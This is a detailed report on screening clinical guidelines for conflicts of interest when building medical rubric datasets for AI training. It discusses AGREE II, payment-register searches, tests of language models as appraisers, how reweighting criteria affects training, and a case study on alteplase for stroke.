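Spithoff, Leece and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers of the opioid crisis*, re-examined 13 guidelines on prescribing opioids for chronic pain that other researchers had already scored. They adapted the red flags from Lenzer and colleagues into seven items and searched websites, journal papers and Google for undeclared ties. The guideline with the highest overall AGREE II score, from the American Pain Society and the American Academy of Pain Medicine, had five red flags. The four highest-scoring guidelines had 13 red flags in total, nearly as many as the 15 in the four lowest-scoring guidelines.

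The comparison isn't quite a fair test of AGREE II, because Spithoff and colleagues used its overall score, which covers far more than editorial independence, and some red flags concern missing methodologists or patients. But their searches also found conflicts that an appraiser reading only the guideline would have missed. Five guidelines had a chair with industry ties, and for three of them, that information came from other documents.

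One of those three guidelines came from the US Departments of Veterans Affairs and Defense. Its co-chair sat on the board of a patient group that received more than 90% of its funding from drug companies. A builder who trusted the guideline because a government wrote it would have missed this conflict, and so would one who searched only for payments to the co-chair.

Yamamoto and colleagues came closer to a direct test, but they used the AGREE II score for rigour, counting guidelines that scored 60% or less as low quality. Guidelines with at least one undeclared payment had lower odds of being low quality (odds ratio 0.57), but the interval ran from 0.11 to 3.04. With only 23 guidelines, the study couldn't show whether undeclared payments go with much better or much worse guidelines.

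The Danish study *Underreporting of conflicts of interest in clinical practice guidelines* covers 45 guidelines, only one of which had a conflict-of-interest statement. That statement named three of the guideline's four authors, and all three had conflicts. In two other guidelines, the researchers found that no author had a conflict. Those two would get a 1 on item 23, which covers members' interests, because they included no declarations, while the guideline with three conflicted authors could score higher because it disclosed their conflicts.

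Real scores can be just as hard to interpret. In *A review of the quality of current diabetes clinical practice guidelines*, the Canadian Task Force on Preventive Health Care's guideline scored 58% for editorial independence and the Canadian Diabetes Association's scored 92%. Nobody compared the scores with payments, so the higher score may reflect fewer conflicts or just better reporting. *Quality Assessment of Clinical Practice Guidelines on the Treatment of Hepatocellular Carcinoma* gave its strongest AGREE II recommendation to a European guideline whose authors disclosed ties to Bayer, which sells a drug for liver cancer. The reviewers warned that these ties might still have biased the advice.

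Relying on written policies is no safer a shortcut. *Financial Relationships between Organizations That Produce Clinical Practice Guidelines* found that, of 41 organisations whose policies said most panel members must be free of conflicts, 25 (61%) had produced a guideline in which most members disclosed ties to biomedical companies. A society can also change a panel's advice after the panel finishes its work, and looking up the panel's members would not reveal this. UNC School of Medicine describes a study led by Jeffrey Sonis, which found that most approval processes at US specialty societies could undermine a panel's independence.

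### Company influence on the trials

A panel with no conflicts can still give slanted advice if it relies on slanted trials. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane review by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, compared drug and device studies with and without company funding. Company-funded studies reached favourable conclusions 34% more often (interval 19% to 51%). This evidence is firmer than that on guideline panels because the interval does not include zero.

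Nejstgaard and colleagues cite another Cochrane review, which found that systematic reviews with company funding or conflicted authors reached favourable conclusions about twice as often as others (relative risk 1.98, interval 1.26 to 3.11). Replacing a panel's evidence rating with one from a systematic review therefore helps only if the reviewers are independent.

Company influence on trials could also make panel conflicts look less important than they are. If panels with and without ties recommend the same drug because they relied on the same biased trial, comparing their recommendations will show no difference.

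Company-funded trials are often technically good. Lundh and colleagues found that they did about as well as other trials on randomisation and follow-up, and better on blinding (keeping people from knowing who got which treatment). Sponsors can still influence results through choices that these measures don't cover. In 2006, Heres and colleagues reviewed trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs with one another. The overall result favoured the sponsor's drug in 90% of the company-funded trials, even though the competing drugs couldn't all have been the best.

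GRADE assessors have to find a problem with the evidence before they lower a rating, so a company paying for a trial isn't enough on its own. Company influence can occur at several steps.

| What the sponsor did | GRADE step that may catch it | How it can go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Tested its drug against too low a dose of a rival | Indirectness | The assessors don't know the usual dose |
| Measured a laboratory result instead of symptoms or deaths | Indirectness | The panel accepts the laboratory result as the goal of treatment |
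| Left out an outcome that went badly | Risk of bias | Nobody can compare the paper with the original plan |
| Left a disappointing trial unpublished | Publication bias | The published trials are large and agree |

Unpublished trials can greatly change how effective a treatment appears. Turner and colleagues (2008) compared journal articles on antidepressants with the records that companies had given the US regulator. In the journals, 94% of the trials looked positive, while the regulator judged only 51% to be positive. Assessors who relied on the journals alone could have rated the evidence too highly even if they applied every GRADE step carefully.

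In its handbook, Cochrane asks review authors to consider whether a trial raises "notable concern" about conflicts of interest, and they can use TACIT, the Tool for Addressing Conflicts of Interest in Trials, to do this in a structured way. AMSTAR 2, a checklist for judging systematic reviews, has one item on whether the reviewers reported who funded the trials and another on the reviewers' own conflicts. A rubric builder can check those two items in a few minutes, though neither shows whether funding changed a result.

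### What each check can catch

The table compares the four ways of screening a source. Few studies have tested these checks directly, so most entries are based on how each check works.

| Kind of conflict | AGREE II | Checking the panel | Choosing an independent body | Judging the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared company fees | Yes, though good disclosure can raise the score | Yes | Usually, if the body enforces its rules | Only if the advice goes beyond the evidence |
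| Undeclared company fees | No | Yes, where a register covers both the company and the person | Only if the body searches registers itself | Same |
| Company money for the society | Partly, if it paid for the guideline | Partly, through accounts and sponsor lists | Yes, if the body takes no such money | Same |
| Income from performing a test | Only if the panel reports it | Partly, by counting specialties | Partly, if few members perform the test | Same |
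| A long-held opinion | Only if the panel reports it | Partly, through members' publications | Partly, if the rules cover it | Same |
| Political pressure | Rarely | No | No, if officials control the body | Sometimes, if the advice changes and the evidence doesn't |
| Company influence on trials | No | No | Partly, if the body looks for unpublished trials | Sometimes |

Judging the evidence is the most widely applicable check, but it doesn't show why a panel gave unsupported advice. It also works only if someone other than the panel does the judging. A builder with time for two checks would do well to add a payment search, which can find a motive.

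### A study that could settle the dispute

The pooled studies were probably too small to detect a modest effect. Under the standard formula, a study would need about 320 guidelines in each group, or 640 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 53% and 42% of guidelines being favourable. Nejstgaard and colleagues could pool only 86.

One proposal is to match documents that address the same question, although good matches would probably be hard to find. Researchers could compare panels that considered the same drug for the same patients at about the same time. They would record each member's specialty, vote, and payments from relevant companies before publication. Independent methodologists, who wouldn't know which panel had conflicts, would then judge whether each recommendation went beyond the evidence. This would be a better outcome measure than whether the panel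 favoured the drug, because an unbiased panel would also favour a good drug.

Separate appraisers could score the same guidelines with AGREE II without seeing the payment records. Researchers could then test whether low ratings on item 23 identify the panels whose members received payments, and whether either the ratings or the payment records predict advice that goes beyond the evidence.

Good records would make it much easier to study whether conflicts change recommendations. ACP's *Conflicts of Interest Management* (2026), a table from the American College of Physicians, lists each member's interests for an April meeting, including recent publications, and shows which topics they could discuss or vote on. One member had to stay out of work on obesity and menopause while running a site for a study funded by Grail, a company that sells a cancer blood test. After that role ended on 15 April,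 the college rated the conflict as low and let the member take part in all topics. If more organisations published such tables with the votes, researchers could compare what members recommended before and after a conflict ended.

An experiment could go further by randomly assigning experts who already have ties, and similar experts who don't, to mock panels. It would have to rely on existing ties because researchers can't randomly give doctors consulting fees. Each panel would see the same evidence summary and vote on the same question. Including primary care doctors without ties would help show whether any difference came from money or specialist training. Mock panels have less at stake than real ones, so the experiment might underestimate the effect.

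If panels with ties went beyond the evidence no more often than panels without them, builders could stop searching for payments and spend that time on the trials. If panels with ties did so more often and item 23 of AGREE II failed to identify them, builders would have to stop using AGREE II to screen for conflicts.

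## Whether people or language models can screen a whole rubric dataset

Rubric builders have to choose their checks before anyone knows how much conflicts of interest change recommendations. How much work each check takes depends largely on how often they must repeat it. They appraise a guideline once, however many criteria come from it, but have to judge the evidence separately for each criterion, or at least for each recommendation. *How Evidence-Based Are the Recommendations in Evidence-Based Guidelines?* scored each guideline as a whole with the original AGREE instrument, then analysed the evidence for its treatment recommendations separately.

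### The cost in hours

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality of Guidelines Using the AGREE II Tool*, estimate that each guideline takes two to four trained assessors 1.5 hours each. For a dataset that draws 6,000 criteria from 200 guidelines, using four assessors per guideline would take 200 × 4 × 1.5 = 1,200 hours, or about 30 weeks of full-time work for one person.

Some appraisers are much faster. In *Improvement of Clinical Practice Guideline Appraisal by Human Experts and AI Agents* (2026), two methodologists each scored six guidelines on knee ligament reconstruction. One averaged 15.0 minutes per guideline and the other 7.4. At 15 minutes, the same job would take 200 hours. But the faster methodologist's scores matched published scores less closely, and 15 minutes leaves little time to look for a separate conflict-of-interest policy. The safer figure for planning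 a conflict screen is 1.5 hours.

Nobody seems to have published how long a payment search takes. Only the appraisal times in the table come from studies, and the other figures are assumptions.

| Check | Assumption | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| AGREE II, four appraisers | 1.5 hours each per guideline | 1,200 |
| AGREE II, two appraisers | 1.5 hours each per guideline | 600 |
| Payment search, whole panel | 15 members per guideline, 5 minutes each | 250 |
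| Payment search, chair and first author only | 2 people per guideline, 5 minutes each | 33 |
| Choosing by institution | 40 issuing bodies, 2 hours each | 80 |
| Judging the evidence | 6,000 criteria, 1 hour each | 6,000 |

A large developer could manage the AGREE II appraisals. If the 262 physicians who worked on HealthBench had shared the 1,200 hours, each would have spent less than five. Judging the evidence would take one person about three years at an hour per criterion, which is optimistic when no recent systematic review exists. Criteria based on the same recommendation can share an assessment, so if each recommendation supports three criteria, the evidence work falls to 2,000 hours.

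### GPT-4o as an appraiser

Wang and colleagues also tested whether a language model could do the appraisal. They used 28 guidelines that human appraisers had already scored with AGREE II, all on therapeutic drug monitoring (measuring drug levels in a patient's blood, usually to adjust the dose). GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored each guideline four times and took about three minutes per guideline. At that speed, it could score the 200 guidelines once in under ten hours.

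The model's scores agreed fairly well with the human ones. The intraclass correlation (ICC), where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none beyond chance, was 0.753, with an uncertainty range of 0.532 to 0.854. This may overstate the model's ability, because the human scores appeared in a journal in 2020 and could have been in its training data.

A builder who sets a minimum score needs accurate individual scores, and GPT-4o's were much less reliable. Its domain scores averaged 12.5 percentage points above the human ones, but a single score could be expected to fall anywhere from 31 points below the human score to 56 points above it. Wang and colleagues counted a difference of up to 33.3 points as acceptable, and 81.5% of domain scores met that standard. That standard is too loose for conflict screening, because a guideline that people scored at 45% for editorial independence could get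 75% from the model and pass a 60% threshold.

GPT-4o tended to score good guidelines higher than people did and poor ones lower, so subtracting 12.5 points from every score wouldn't solve the problem. Wang and colleagues suggest using models to exclude low-quality guidelines quickly, but a builder who did so might therefore discard some that human appraisers would have kept.

Accuracy also varied by domain. The model's average was 0.2 points lower than the human average for clarity of presentation, but 22.3 points higher for stakeholder involvement. The four items with the lowest consistency between the model and people included item 22, on the funder's influence, but not item 23, on panel members' interests.

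Wan and colleagues found larger gaps when they compared GPT-4o with human appraisers on 54 day-surgery documents. According to Altammami, Ares-Rufo and colleagues (2026), in *Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development*, the model gave scores between 22 and 60 percentage points higher, depending on the domain. The human average for editorial independence was 26.4%, so the model's average must have been at least 48%. Altammami and colleagues add that models tended to credit guidelines with steps the guidelines didn't describe, especially on stakeholder involvement. If a model did the same with declarations of interest, it could give a guideline that contained none a high score for managing conflicts.

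In an earlier test, described in a 2024 conference abstract, ChatGPT-4 instead gave guidelines lower scores overall than human appraisers had. It scored 15 guidelines three times each, and the gap was largest in editorial independence. A builder therefore can't assume that models always err in the same direction, and should first compare the model with human appraisers on a sample of the dataset's own guidelines.

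### Clearer instructions for people and software

Human appraisers disagree too, partly because the AGREE II manual leaves the middle of the scale vague. *Improvement of Clinical Practice Guideline Appraisal* describes this problem in the scoring of 227 rehabilitation guidelines in English and Chinese. In the first round, ICCs among the four trained appraisers ranged from −0.09 to 0.66 across the six domains, and a meeting raised the range to 0.43–0.81. The range rose to 0.84–0.93 after the researchers wrote a workbook that reduced the seven-point scale to three levels of performance and gave examples for each item. Practice may explain some of the gain, because the appraisers were scoring the guidelines for the third time.

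The researchers next gave the workbook to two AI agents, one based on DeepSeek-R1 and the other on OpenAI's o1-mini. Each agent looked up the relevant instructions, rated an item from 1 to 7 and wrote a justification. The table shows the agents' average agreement with two human experts on 221 of the guidelines.

| Agent | ICC with AGREE II alone | ICC with the workbook added |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.613 | 0.709 |
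| o1-mini | 0.629 | 0.687 |

The two experts' agreement with each other was 0.752, and the workbook brought DeepSeek-R1 much closer to that level. However, the agents were following instructions from the same team whose scores served as the standard, so higher agreement shows that they applied the team's approach more faithfully, not that the approach is right. The study also used a modified ICC, so its figures aren't directly comparable with those from Wang and colleagues.

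On the six knee guidelines, DeepSeek-R1 took 5.4 minutes per guideline, and its scores had an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.711 with the published scores, compared with 0.734 and 0.651 for the two methodologists. This is encouraging, but six guidelines are a small test. Even with the workbook, the agents sometimes cited the wrong section or read too much into ambiguous text, and they could miss information depending on where it appeared in a long document.

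A workbook could help even a builder who doesn't use a model. For item 23, it could give the score for a panel that only reminded members of their interests and the score for one that barred conflicted members from voting.

### Why conflicts of interest are hard to find in the text

Conflict-of-interest statements often appear outside the main guideline, in a supplement, a handbook or a page on a society's website. Wang and colleagues didn't upload the supplements that some guidelines in their study cited. They report that this made little difference in most cases, but a builder looking mainly for declarations should collect these documents before running a model.

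*Conflict of Interest Disclosures for Clinical Practice Guidelines* covered 250 guidelines in an American database and found that only 87 had public disclosures for all authors. Another 63 had disclosures that the public couldn't see. Among the 227 rehabilitation guidelines, 89 didn't report their funding. A model instructed to return a number from 1 to 7 can't mark such cases as unknown unless the builder adds "unknown" to the permitted answers.

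Models may still be useful for finding the declarations that do exist, since this is mostly a matter of searching text. When DeepSeek-R1 applied the RIGHT reporting checklist to the rehabilitation guidelines, its agreement with the human consensus (ICC) was 0.624 for funding and interests, compared with 0.467 for basic information.

Even a model that matched human appraisers perfectly would miss undeclared payments. *Underreporting of conflicts of interest in clinical practice guidelines* found conflicts among 53% of guideline authors in Denmark, but only 2% had disclosed any.

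### Models that search payment records

Access to a payment register can therefore help more than reading more carefully. In 2024, researchers reported using ChatGPT to check 294 American authors who had written articles about three drugs for nasal polyps. The model compared each author's workplace with the details in Open Payments and extracted the author's declared ties to five companies. In a manually checked sample, 113 of 116 matches (97.4%) and 1,091 of 1,100 extracted disclosures (99.2%) were correct.

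These results are much better than those for AGREE II, probably because the questions have definite answers. But ChatGPT compared workplaces only for authors whose names were already found in the register, so the test doesn't show how often the method misses someone who changed their surname. If the same error rate applied to 3,000 panel members, nearly 80 matches would be wrong. A person should confirm any match that could lead a builder to reject a guideline.

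In *A large language model-based tool for identifying relationships to industry*, DeBono, Amar and colleagues (2025) tested InfluenceMapper, which reads disclosures using a version of GPT-4o-mini trained on 7,861 annotated papers. They ran it on 2,046 studies of whether benzene, cobalt or aspartame causes cancer. When InfluenceMapper reported that a company had funded a study, it was almost always right. It made more mistakes about individual authors' ties to companies, particularly about who had received research money directly.

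Several weaknesses in the work by DeBono and colleagues would also affect guideline screening. The program that extracted text from the papers failed completely on 15% of them, mostly older scans. Language models were poor at recognising industry groups with neutral names, such as the Benzene Health Research Consortium, so people had to classify the organisations. The researchers also didn't measure how many ties the tool missed. Missed ties matter more to a dataset builder than false alarms, which a person can dismiss.

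Other projects also rely only on what authors declare. Ohio State College of Medicine's *Large language model assisted study examines conflicts of interest* describes using GPT-4o to analyse conflicts in cancer trials, and *The Search for Conflicts of Interest* (2025) presents a system for extracting declared interests from scientific papers. Another 2024 conference abstract describes a plan to have ChatGPT-4 sort the interests declared in WHO guidelines into confirmed, potential and no conflict, but gives no results.

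Some registers delete old entries. The Danish list used in the underreporting study removed a doctor's tie to a company as soon as the collaboration ended. A tool that searched such a list today could miss a consulting contract that was active when the panel voted, so the builder would need an archived copy.

Newer models may appraise guidelines better, but there seems to be no test of the latest ones on AGREE II. The closest evidence comes from *Agreement Between Large Language Models, Human Reviewers, and Authors* (2026), which tested ChatGPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on STROBE, a checklist for reporting observational studies. Across 17 rheumatology articles, the models, five human reviewers and the articles' own authors agreed on 85.0% of ratings. The paper concludes that the models are more dependable for straightforward checks than as a replacement for expert judgement. Deciding whether a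 panel adequately managed its conflicts requires expert judgement.

Software can't yet grade evidence on its own either. Altammami and colleagues describe one tool that was 97% accurate on imprecision but only 73% accurate on risk of bias. Another did better on risk of bias than on inconsistency, where it scored only 0.31 out of 1. A builder could use such tools to prepare an assessment, but a methodologist would have to check it.

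### Cheap checks first

It makes sense to run the quick checks on every source and save expert time for criteria that name a drug, device or test, because a company can profit directly if a model learns to recommend its product. A company has much less to gain from a criterion that rewards asking about chest pain or explaining a result in plain words. In the invented rubric for the man with a calcium score of 140, only the line about the statin clearly needs an expert's attention.

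Software can find most of these criteria by searching for product names. A language model can look for less obvious ones, such as "offers medication for weight loss", which names no drug but would benefit the few companies that sell such drugs.

The next table applies this approach to the 200 guidelines, assuming that 60 of them both supply criteria about products and raise a concern in the first three steps, such as a paid chair or missing declarations.

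| Step | Check | Applied to | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the issuing body's rules on industry money and political control | 40 bodies | 80 |
| 2 | Have a model find the panel list, funding statement and declarations, and a person confirm them in 10 minutes | 200 guidelines | 33 |
| 3 | Search payment registers for the chair and first author | 400 people | 33 |
| 4 | Search for the other 13 panel members | 60 guidelines | 65 |
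| 5 | Have two people appraise the guideline with AGREE II | 60 guidelines | 180 |
| 6 | Judge the evidence | 300 criteria about products with the most points | 300 |

The total is about 700 hours, versus about 7,500 for checking every institution, panel, guideline and criterion in full. In step 2, the model should copy out each statement and give its location instead of producing a score. A person can then quickly confirm that the statement exists, which helps because the agents tend to cite the wrong section.

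Step 6 should include criteria from guidelines that raised no concern earlier, because the other steps can't detect slanted trials or ties missing from every register. A builder short of time could drop step 5 first, since the payment search and the evidence check are more likely to find a conflict that matters. The builder would then miss some faults in how the panel developed its guideline.

### Thresholds and definitions

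Screeners who concentrate on products can miss harmful criteria that don't mention any. In 2017, American cardiology societies lowered the threshold for high blood pressure from 140/90 to 130/80, which raised the share of American adults classified as having it from about 32% to 46%. The change doesn't show that industry influenced the panel, and the guideline didn't recommend drugs for everyone newly included. But a criterion that rewards a model for telling someone with a reading of 134/82 that they have high blood pressure could lead to more prescriptions, even though it names no drug.

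Med Evidence Bench, the Chinese benchmark that links criteria to source passages, shows how much of a dataset might be affected. Zhao and colleagues classify only 254 of its 1,536 items (16.5%) as medication assessment, compared with 532 as diagnosis and 244 as classification. A search for tests would catch some of the diagnostic items but could miss others that depend on a cut-off or a definition of disease. The benchmark also treats misuse of a key threshold as a safety-critical error, so a model that uses a different but defensible cut-off could lose all its points for the item.

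The builder should therefore also flag criteria that determine who counts as ill, at high risk or eligible for treatment. In a dataset based on laboratory results, many criteria would be flagged, so screening would save less work. But many of them may use the same threshold, which the builder has to examine only once.

Experts can check a random sample of the criteria that the filter skipped to see whether it still misses too many problems. If they find none in a sample of 200, the share of skipped criteria with a problem is probably below 1.5%, using the standard approximation of 3 ÷ 200 for a 95% upper limit. If they find several, the builder should widen the filter and draw a new sample.

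## What to do with a criterion whose source fails a check

A failed check is a reason to review a criterion, but it doesn't show that the advice is wrong. The builder can delete the criterion, find it a better source, lower its points, reword it, or send it to a specialist without conflicts of interest. No published study seems to compare models trained after each of these changes, so the choice depends on how the scoring works and how advice from conflicted panels has turned out in the past.

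### Five ways to handle a doubtful criterion

Deleting the criterion is quick and stops the rubric from rewarding the advice. This suits a criterion that does little more than name a product, such as one that gives points for a particular brand when cheaper equivalents work as well. But the model's behaviour on that subject will no longer affect its score, which is dangerous if the subject is safety.

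Suppose a stroke guideline fails the panel check and the builder deletes every criterion that came from it, including one that deducted 6 points for recommending a clot-dissolving drug to someone who has had a brain bleed. The rubric has 20 positive points available. One answer earns 14 of them but makes that mistake, and another earns 12 and doesn't. With the penalty, they score 40% and 60%. Without it, they score 70% and 60%, so training would favour the dangerous answer. The builder also had little reason to delete the penalty, because fees from the drug's maker would be unlikely to lead a panel to warn against using the drug.

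Replacing the source keeps the subject in the rubric and takes little work if an independent body has already answered the question. But the builder may keep looking until some document supports the existing criterion. To prevent this, the builder can decide which sources to try, and in what order, before reading their recommendations. If the best available source contradicts the criterion, the builder has to change the criterion.

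Lowering the points is easy for thousands of criteria at once. But points also reflect how much something matters to the patient. An emergency treatment with uncertain evidence may matter more than well-proven advice about a mild rash, and if the treatment is worth only 1 point, a model loses almost nothing by ignoring it. Lowering the points also leaves the criterion's wording unchanged, so an answer that states the advice too confidently still earns the remaining points.

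Rewording works when the advice is reasonable but too firm, as with the invented statin criterion, but not when the advice is harmful. The person doing it needs to be able to read the evidence. A criterion with several conditions is also harder to grade consistently, though the builder can sometimes fix this by splitting it in two.

A specialist without ties can help when no independent source covers the question. But specialists may follow a guideline they doubt for fear of being sued. *Why we can't trust clinical guidelines* (2013), a BMJ feature, describes how high-dose steroids became the standard treatment for spinal cord injuries in the early 1990s. A Cochrane review supported the treatment, but its only author consulted for steroid manufacturers and had led the main trial. In a poll of more than 1,000 neurosurgeons, only 11% thought the treatment was safe and effective, yet 60% said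 they would keep prescribing it. In 2013, the Congress of Neurological Surgeons reversed the advice, citing evidence of harmful side effects, including death.

A builder who had asked those surgeons what they would do for a patient might have kept a harmful criterion. It is better to ask what the evidence shows, and to ask specialists from more than one field if their answers are likely to differ.

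| What the builder finds | What to do with the criterion |
|---|---|
| Independent evidence supports the advice as worded | Keep it and cite the independent source |
| The advice is reasonable but too firm | Reword it |
| The advice does more harm than good | Delete it, and add a penalty for giving the advice if it is dangerous |
| The matter is serious and no independent source covers it | Send it to specialists, and keep any penalties for dangerous errors in the meantime |
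| The matter is minor and the evidence is uncertain | Lower its points or delete it |

### How a change in points affects training

A small change in points can change which answer a model learns from. Suppose a rubric has 20 points, 5 of them for naming a drug. Answer A earns those 5 plus 8 others, and Answer B earns 11 without naming the drug.

| Points for naming the drug | Answer A | Answer B |
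|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13/20 = 65% | 11/20 = 55% |
| 3 | 11/18 = 61% | 11/18 = 61% |
| 1 | 9/16 = 56% | 11/16 = 69% |
| 0 (criterion deleted) | 8/15 = 53% | 11/15 = 73% |

Training with the original rubric favours answers like A, but it favours answers like B if the drug is worth 1 point or nothing. The order changes at 3 points because B leads by 3 points on everything else.

Cutting the criterion from 5 points to 4 might make no difference. Answer A would still outscore B, by 63% to 58%. Some training algorithms divide each answer's distance from the group average by the spread of scores in the group. If A and B were the only answers in the group, such an algorithm would push the model towards A just as strongly as before. Groups are usually larger, so the effect of cutting points is more gradual, but trimming them as a precaution may not make the model learn the advice less firmly.

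Rewording the criterion lets the model earn points by discussing the drug well, whereas deleting it means the model earns nothing for discussing the drug, well or badly. Suppose the 5 points now go to an answer that presents the drug as one option and mentions its main risk. Answer A named the drug without doing either, so it falls to 8/20, or 40%. Answer B still scores 55%, but it would score 16/20, or 80%, if it did both.

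The builder can test a change to a criterion before training. If the grader's verdicts on a sample of answers are saved, the builder can delete the criterion or change its points, recalculate the scores, and count how many pairs of answers swap places in the ranking. If the builder rewords the criterion, the grader has to grade the sample on it again.

### A stroke recommendation and the four checks

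Most strokes happen when a clot blocks an artery in the brain. Alteplase, also called tPA, can dissolve the clot but can also cause bleeding in the brain. *Use of Intravenous tPA for the Management of Acute Ischemic Stroke* (Edlow, Smith and colleagues, 2013) is a policy on the drug written for the American College of Emergency Physicians (ACEP) and the American Academy of Neurology.

The policy recommended that doctors offer alteplase to eligible patients they could treat within 3 hours of the first symptoms, and consider it for those they could treat between 3 and 4.5 hours. Under ACEP's scheme, the first recommendation was Level A (high clinical certainty) and the second was Level B (moderate certainty).

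The policy names its funders, the two societies themselves, and lists every member's interests in detail. But it doesn't state that the funders didn't influence the content, and its account of the methods doesn't describe anyone sitting out a discussion or vote. An AGREE II appraiser might fairly rate each of the two editorial independence items 3 or 4, which gives a domain score between 33% and 50%, below the usual 60% threshold.

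The panel check gives a mixed result. Three of the eight members declared ties to companies that sold alteplase. One had advised Genentech in 2010, one was on Boehringer Ingelheim's speakers' bureau, and one had been on that bureau until April 2011. The BMJ feature raised the count to seven by including links to a foundation for education in neurological emergencies. All of the $97,000 donated to the foundation in 2008 came from drug companies, including $50,000 from Genentech. Seven members had also published or lectured on the merits of alteplase for stroke, and the panel included no known sceptic.

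Three of the panel's eight members have conflicts, so it meets the Institute of Medicine's rule that conflicted members be a minority. If the indirect links also count as conflicts, it fails. The panel also has at least two of the red flags listed by Lenzer and colleagues, because several members have conflicts and there are signs of stacking.

Someone who searched Open Payments and skipped the declarations would have missed all this and passed the panel. Niforatos and Pescatore (2019), in *Financial relationships with industry among guideline authors*, looked up the authors in that register for 2013 to 2017 and found nobody on the 2013 policy who had received $5,000 or more in a year from one company in the field. But ACEP's board approved the policy in June 2012, before the register's data begin, and the member who had advised Genentech worked in Canada.

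A builder who preferred independent bodies would have turned to Cochrane. According to the BMJ feature, a Cochrane review found that alteplase raised the rate of fatal bleeding in the brain nearly fourfold, and that clot-dissolving drugs overall were associated with 30 extra deaths per 1,000 patients by the end of follow-up. The figure for extra deaths is a poor guide to alteplase given within 3 hours because it combines several drugs, including streptokinase, which had done badly in stroke trials.

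Edlow and colleagues drew their evidence mainly from the NINDS study, a two-part US government trial, for the first 3 hours and from ECASS III, a European trial, for the later period.

| Result | NINDS, within 3 hours: alteplase / placebo | ECASS III, 3–4.5 hours: alteplase / placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Little or no disability at three months | 39% / 26% | 52% / 45% |
| Bleeding in the brain that caused symptoms | 6% / 0.6% | 7.9% / 3.5% |
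| Deaths by three months | 17% / 21% | 7.7% / 8.4% |

The differences in deaths could be due to chance. In the NINDS study, doctors would have to treat about eight people for one more to recover with little or no disability, compared with 14 in ECASS III.

Critics objected that stroke severity differed between the NINDS groups. Among patients treated between 91 and 180 minutes after their symptoms began, 29 of those given alteplase had very mild strokes, compared with seven of those given placebo. An independent committee adjusted for this and still found about twice the odds of a good outcome with alteplase. But other trials, which mostly treated people later, had found no benefit. A commentator in ACEP News (2013) questioned whether one positive trial and a weaker pooled analysis justified a Level A recommendation. The panel was within ACEP's rules, which allowed that grade for a well-designed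 trial, but an assessor using GRADE might well have rated the certainty no higher than moderate.

### The 2015 revision and later evidence

ACEP changed the process and the people when it revised its tPA policy. *ACEP Board Approves tPA Clinical Policy* (ACEP Now, 2015) reports that trained methodologists graded the studies and that the revision had no Level A recommendations. The neurology academy no longer took part. Niforatos and Pescatore found no payments above their threshold to any of the revision's authors.

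| Time since symptoms began | 2013 policy | 2015 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Within 3 hours | Level A: "should be offered" | Level B: "should be offered and may be given" to selected patients |
| 3 to 4.5 hours | Level B: "should be considered" | Level B: "may be offered and may be given" to carefully selected patients |

Steinberg's *Intravenous tPA For Acute Ischemic Stroke* gives the new wording for the first 3 hours, and the American College of Emergency Physicians' *Intravenous tPA for acute ischemic stroke* gives it for the later period. Under the revision, doctors should also discuss benefits and harms with the patient or family when feasible. The draft's only Level A statement was a warning about bleeding, with a risk of about 7% compared with 1%, as ACEP Now reported that March. The panel moved the warning below the treatment advice and removed the figures after members commented that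 the risk varies from patient to patient.

Niforatos and Pescatore point out that no new high-quality trial explains the lower grade. The published explanation was that methodologists had graded the studies and the college had tightened its handling of conflicts. The lower grade may mean that the first panel's ties had made it too confident, or that methodologists are stricter. We can't tell which from the two policies alone.

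A replacement source can have conflicts of interest too. The American Heart Association kept its top grade for treatment within 3 hours in both 2013 and 2018, so someone who dropped the 2013 ACEP policy could have taken the same advice from the heart association's guideline. But 11 of the 15 authors on that panel declared ties to companies that marketed alteplase.

Later research mostly supports the advice for the first 3 hours. Emberson and colleagues (Lancet, 2014) pooled individual patient records from nine trials. Of patients given alteplase within 3 hours, 32.9% had little or no disability at follow-up, compared with 23.1% of those not given it. Between 3 and 4.5 hours, the figures were 35.3% and 30.1%. Within a week, 2.7% of patients given alteplase had died of bleeding in the brain, compared with 0.4% of the others. Researchers who had run the trials took part in this analysis, so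 it wasn't fully independent.

The evidence for the later period is less settled. Alper and colleagues (2020) reanalysed ECASS III, adjusting for differences between the groups at the start, and found no significant benefit. ACEP still supports treatment up to 4.5 hours in a newer policy on a narrower question, *Use of Thrombolytics for the Management of Acute Ischemic Stroke* (Lo, Carpenter and colleagues, 2024). It concluded at Level B that doctors should still offer a clot-dissolving drug first to patients who are about to have a clot removed mechanically.

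Unlike with steroids for spinal injuries, the panel's failure did not mean that the treatment was wrong, but a more careful process did lower the grade the panel had given it. A builder who deleted the criterion in 2013 would have stopped rewarding models for mentioning a treatment that can prevent disability, while one who left it unchanged would have rewarded them for sounding more certain than the evidence allowed.

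Rewording was the right response. For a question from an emergency doctor, a suitable criterion would be "Advises offering alteplase to an eligible patient within 3 hours, and mentions the risk of bleeding in the brain." For a member of the public with a drooping face, the most important criterion is advice to call an ambulance at once, which neither side of the dispute opposes.

### Keeping a provenance record

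A builder can only make such changes after finding the criteria that a source affects. In a dataset with thousands of lines, finding them requires a provenance record for each criterion. The example record below is for the criterion about the first 3 hours.

| Field | Entry for the stroke criterion |
|---|---|
| Document | ACEP clinical policy on alteplase for stroke |
| Version | Approved 24 June 2015, replacing the policy approved in 2012 |
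| Passage | "should be offered and may be given to selected patients" |
| Certainty | ACEP Level B, moderate |
| Strength | No separate label, so keep the exact wording |
| Panel check | No author with $5,000 or more in a year from one company in the field, 2013–2017 |
| Date checked | December 2018 |
| Reviewer's interests | Niforatos and Pescatore declared none, but Pescatore works in emergency medicine |

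The last field is easy to leave out. Hoffman, who co-wrote the red flags, had consulted on lawsuits about this treatment. A reader who knows that can decide how much weight to give his opinion of the stroke panel. The same applies to any specialist who judges a doubtful criterion for a rubric.

It also helps to record what the builder decided and why. If the builder removes a criterion without a note, another writer may later add it back from the same guideline.

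When a society publishes a new version of a guideline, the builder searches the records for the old version and compares each stored passage with the new text. If neither the passage nor its grade has changed, the builder can update the recorded version and check the new panel. If either has changed, as in 2015, the builder screens the criterion again. Zhao and colleagues designed their versioned records partly for this purpose, but they haven't yet tested them on a guideline revision.

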